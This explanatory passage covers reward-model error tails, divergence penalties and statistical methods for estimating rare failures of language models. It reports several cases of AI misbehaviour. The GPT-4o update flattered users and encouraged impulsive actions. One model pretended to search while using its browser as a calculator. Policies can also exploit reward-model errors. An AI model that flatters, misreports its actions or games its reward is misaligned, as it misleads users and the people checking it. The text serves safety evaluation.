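Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. If the error X and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. In one of their examples without it, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes random errors with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero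 for every value of V, but selecting for ever higher rewards brings the average true value back to 0, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from errors on mediocre outputs.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat appeared light-tailed, although random strings of tokens gave a less clear result for one of the reward models. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but a search can miss strings with higher rewards, and 16,000 samples provide little evidence about much rarer errors.

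A different penalty could make extreme errors more expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

D₂(π ‖ π₀) = log E_π₀[ (π / π₀)² ].

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes turning an almost impossible output into an occasional one. In the example above, the policy that exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs has a Rényi divergence of about 86, and the one that exceeds a million has a divergence of about 977, so the penalty now rises with the size of the error. The penalty for removing a one-in-a-thousand failure is still only 0.001, the same as under KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds how far rewards can rise for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that includes this example. In their experiments, which included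 deliberate attacks on a reward model, higher-order penalties also kept the learned reward closer to a reference reward than KL did. The bound limits how much a policy can exploit errors, but it doesn't ensure that higher rewards mean better outputs.

Developers can also change the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes further training that makes a reward model less likely to overrate unfamiliar outputs. Scoring outputs by a low quantile has much the same aim. Policies trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, while those trained with the original reward model still needed the penalty.

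Limiting rewards to a fixed range would prevent heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this removes any incentive to take very large gains or losses into account. If a developer limited all scores to between −1 and +1, a failure worth −2,000 would count the same as an unnecessary refusal worth −1. Capping only the high scores would avoid this, because severe failures would keep whatever low scores they received from the labels, and the policy would still gain nothing from extreme overrating.

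## Measuring rare failures after training

After training, developers usually compare the new policy with an older one by win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the new policy's output. Win rates can hide both spread and rare failures. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that always scores 1 wins 73.1% of comparisons against one that always scores 0. A policy that scores 3 on half its outputs and 0.04 on the other half has the same win rate against that opponent, although its standard deviation is about 1.5. A few scored outputs per prompt can reveal the spread, but detecting rare failures takes far more, and evaluators have to know what to look for.

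### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, after favourable tests, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. These ratings apply to single outputs rather than pairs, but like pairwise labels, they record what a person liked at the time. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem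 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, based on measures that included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

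The sycophancy was mainly a shift in typical behaviour. OpenAI wrote that the model "skewed towards" overly supportive answers, so someone checking for the problem would probably have found it in a few dozen ordinary conversations. A larger sample wouldn't have helped if nobody was measuring sycophancy.

But a modest shift in typical behaviour can make extreme outputs much more common. Suppose that sycophancy follows a normal distribution, and that an answer becomes dangerous at four standard deviations above the old average. The old model would give a dangerous answer about once in 31,600 outputs. If the average rose by half a standard deviation, the rate would be about 1 in 4,300, more than seven times as high. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each user received one answer a week, dangerous answers would rise from about 16,000 to 116,000 a week. These rates are hypothetical.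 OpenAI published no real ones, so nobody outside the company can say how much more common dangerous answers became.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. A sycophancy evaluation directly measures the shift in typical behaviour. Volunteers could also find rarer failures, but they would have to recognise that an answer they liked was a failure.

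### What a sample without failures can show

When n independent outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a model produces 1,000 outputs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 3/n for n outputs. If one output fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.47% for 1,000 outputs.

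The next table shows how many failure-free outputs a developer would need to establish each claim about a model like the second one, assuming the developer already knows that a failure scores −2,000.

| What the developer wants to establish | Failure rate must be below | Outputs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| It fails less than once in 1,000 outputs | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Its mean is above the steady model's | 1 in 2,001 | About 6,000 |
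| Its CVaR at 1% is above the steady model's | 1 in 200,100 | About 600,000 |

Estimating a rate precisely takes even more samples than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 10 million samples to estimate with a standard error of a tenth of the rate.

Published safety results often give only the failure count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test that found no cases of one misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, and a report on GPT-6 Astra that gives a rate of 0.0%. The paper points out that "zero is not a rate". For the 2,800 runs, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.11%.

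The 3/n bound also holds only if reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 30%, as the physicians who checked messages to patients did, the bound rises to 10/n. Either bound applies only to prompts like those in the test.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI now tests candidate models on prompts from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check its forecasts.

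In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Their forecasts of how often behaviours would occur after release were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes in rate, compared with 7 for a test built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

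This kind of test works well for detecting shifts in typical behaviour, like the one in GPT-4o, if someone looks for them. It is much weaker on rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Making failures common enough to count

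Repeated sampling can reveal failures that a single answer to each prompt would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen had done so for 63.9%.

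Sampling a model enough times to observe rare failures directly takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful output, that output counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

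Even a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama, it rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates using versions of a model from before and after safety training. They reverse the change that training made to the model's token probabilities, and continue in the same direction past the original model until failures become common. They measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

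A reference policy and the policy trained from it would also be a suitable pair. But amplification may not reproduce every form of a failure. For this reason, importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far off in tests on longer pieces of code, while the extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure rare failures without access to the model's internals. They score the severity of each response, keep the prompts with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each round, four rounds lead to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They warn that the result applies to their artificial mix of prompts and doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. If the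 severity scores came from a reward model, the search would lead to the responses that the reward model scores lowest.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast failures from evaluations in which none may have occurred. For each test prompt, they first estimate p, the probability that the prompt elicits the failure. In most of their experiments, they calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which works even when the answer is too rare to appear in a sample.

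They then convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, this pattern makes its logarithm nearly a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

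The line a·s + b is fitted to the log of the fraction of prompts that score above s, using the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score that one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b) / a, converted back to a probability.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and repeating the step gives about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 test prompts, without seeing the model fail.

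To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

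These are large errors by ordinary standards, but a developer could still use the forecasts to see that a risk will grow from one in a million to one in a hundred. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling and checked the answers for a key term, which is closer to measuring real failures. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the straight line continues far beyond the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude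 too low.

Some failures are rare because the prompts that cause them are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 asks about a particular drug interaction, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them, while a million prompts in use would include about 100. Fitting a line to the scores on other prompts could not predict how the model would respond to these.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its risk easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. They allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk score, so that the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new prompts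 by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training only to reduce risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training improved the forecasts much less.

### Using human ratings to limit the tail

A developer can also filter outputs with an automated scorer, if people have rated enough outputs to set the cut-off. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to choose a cut-off that keeps CVaR within a limit. The ratings measure harm, so CVaR here is the average of the highest ratings.

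For each of many prompts, the developer generates several answers, scores them automatically and has people rate how harmful they are. At any given cut-off, some answers have low enough automated scores to pass. The method takes the highest human rating among these answers for each prompt, and calculates the CVaR of these ratings across prompts. It then adds a safety margin:

upper bound = estimated CVaR + 1.645 × standard error.

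The developer picks the loosest cut-off for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter cut-off, stays within the limit. Suppose cut-offs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give upper bounds of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.31. With a limit of 0.25, the developer would choose 0.4. In use, the model would keep generating answers until one scored below 0.4, or decline to respond.

With enough data, the limit holds with 95% confidence even if the automated scorer agrees poorly with people. A poor scorer only means that the model has to generate more answers before one passes the filter.

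Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic language, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. They filtered the answers to at most 32 per prompt. They then used 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and tested it on the rest. The CVaR stayed within the limit for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. As the correlation between the automated scores and the "human" ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78, the model needed fewer attempts.

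Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, rated these answers in place of people, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the automated scorer. Having people rate up to 32 answers to each of 6,000 prompts could require 192,000 judgments. A developer could collect fewer, but would then need a larger safety margin. The worst 10% of 6,000 prompts is 600 prompts, but the worst 0.1% is only six, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The guarantee also fails if the mix of prompts changes.

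A follow-up paper, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), handles changing prompts by adjusting the cut-off after every output. The method assumes nothing about where the prompts come from, but it requires a measure of how harmful each output was. The average of the worst outcomes may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of outputs, T, grows.

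This guarantee is very weak for rare failures. If harm is measured from 0 to 1, one part of the allowed excess after T outputs is about 29/√T for the worst 10% of outcomes and 2,550/√T for the worst 1%. After a million outputs, these are about 0.03 and 2.55. The second figure places no limit on harm, since harm can't exceed 1. The method may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

### Blind spots in the scores

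Chen and colleagues mention that a Bradley-Terry reward could replace direct human ratings. The limit would then apply only to the learned scores, and the measured tail would miss failures that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 outputs are unnecessary refusals and 100 contain the wrong drug dose that most raters overlooked. As before, the learned score is −4.6 for each refusal and +0.05 for each wrong dose. The worst 1% of outputs are then all refusals, so the CVaR at 1% is −4.6, the same as if every dose were correct. Scoring ten million outputs would make this estimate more precise, but the worst 1% would still include no wrong doses.

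Human labels can help to correct an automated judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human-labelled outputs to estimate the judge's hit rate t, the share of failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of sound outputs it flags. If the true failure rate is p, then

share flagged = f + (t − f) × p.

The developer can solve this for p. Feng and colleagues widen the margin of error to allow for uncertainty about t and f. Their example uses a maximum acceptable failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

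The correction works much less well for rare failures. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. It would flag 1% of outputs from a model that never fails and 1.089% from a model that fails 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 human labels, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 0.31 percentage points, more than three times the 0.089-point difference the developer is trying to detect. The 1,000 outputs would also contain only about one failure, too few to estimate the hit rate. People therefore have to check the flagged outputs, as well as some that the judge passed.

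### An order for checking a trained model

1. Define the failures and the acceptable rate before testing. The list should include gradual changes such as sycophancy as well as obvious harms. Lottery questions can help to set the acceptable rate and the severity of each failure.
2. Sample outputs to prompts that resemble real use, with several outputs for each prompt to measure spread. Keep deliberately hostile prompts in a separate test.
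3. Score every output automatically, preferably with more than one scorer trained on different data.
4. Have people review the worst-scored outputs and a random sample of the rest, without telling them which is which. Plant some known failures to find out how many the reviewers miss.
5. Report upper bounds along with the number of failures found, the source of the prompts, the reviewers' detection rate and the assumed severity.

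Suppose a developer samples 100,000 outputs. Reviewers check the 1,000 with the lowest scores and find 60 failures, which is 0.06% of the whole sample. They then check 3,000 of the other 99,000 at random and find none. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of those 99,000 could still be failures. The total failure rate could therefore be up to about 0.16%, before allowing for chance in which outputs the model produced.

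If reviewers catch only half of the planted failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to about 0.32%. With a failure score of −2,000, the CVaR at 1% could then be as low as about −640. Most of the uncertainty comes from outputs that the automated scores didn't mark as suspicious. Reviewers would have to check about 60,000 of those outputs without finding a failure to bring their bound down to 1 in 10,000.
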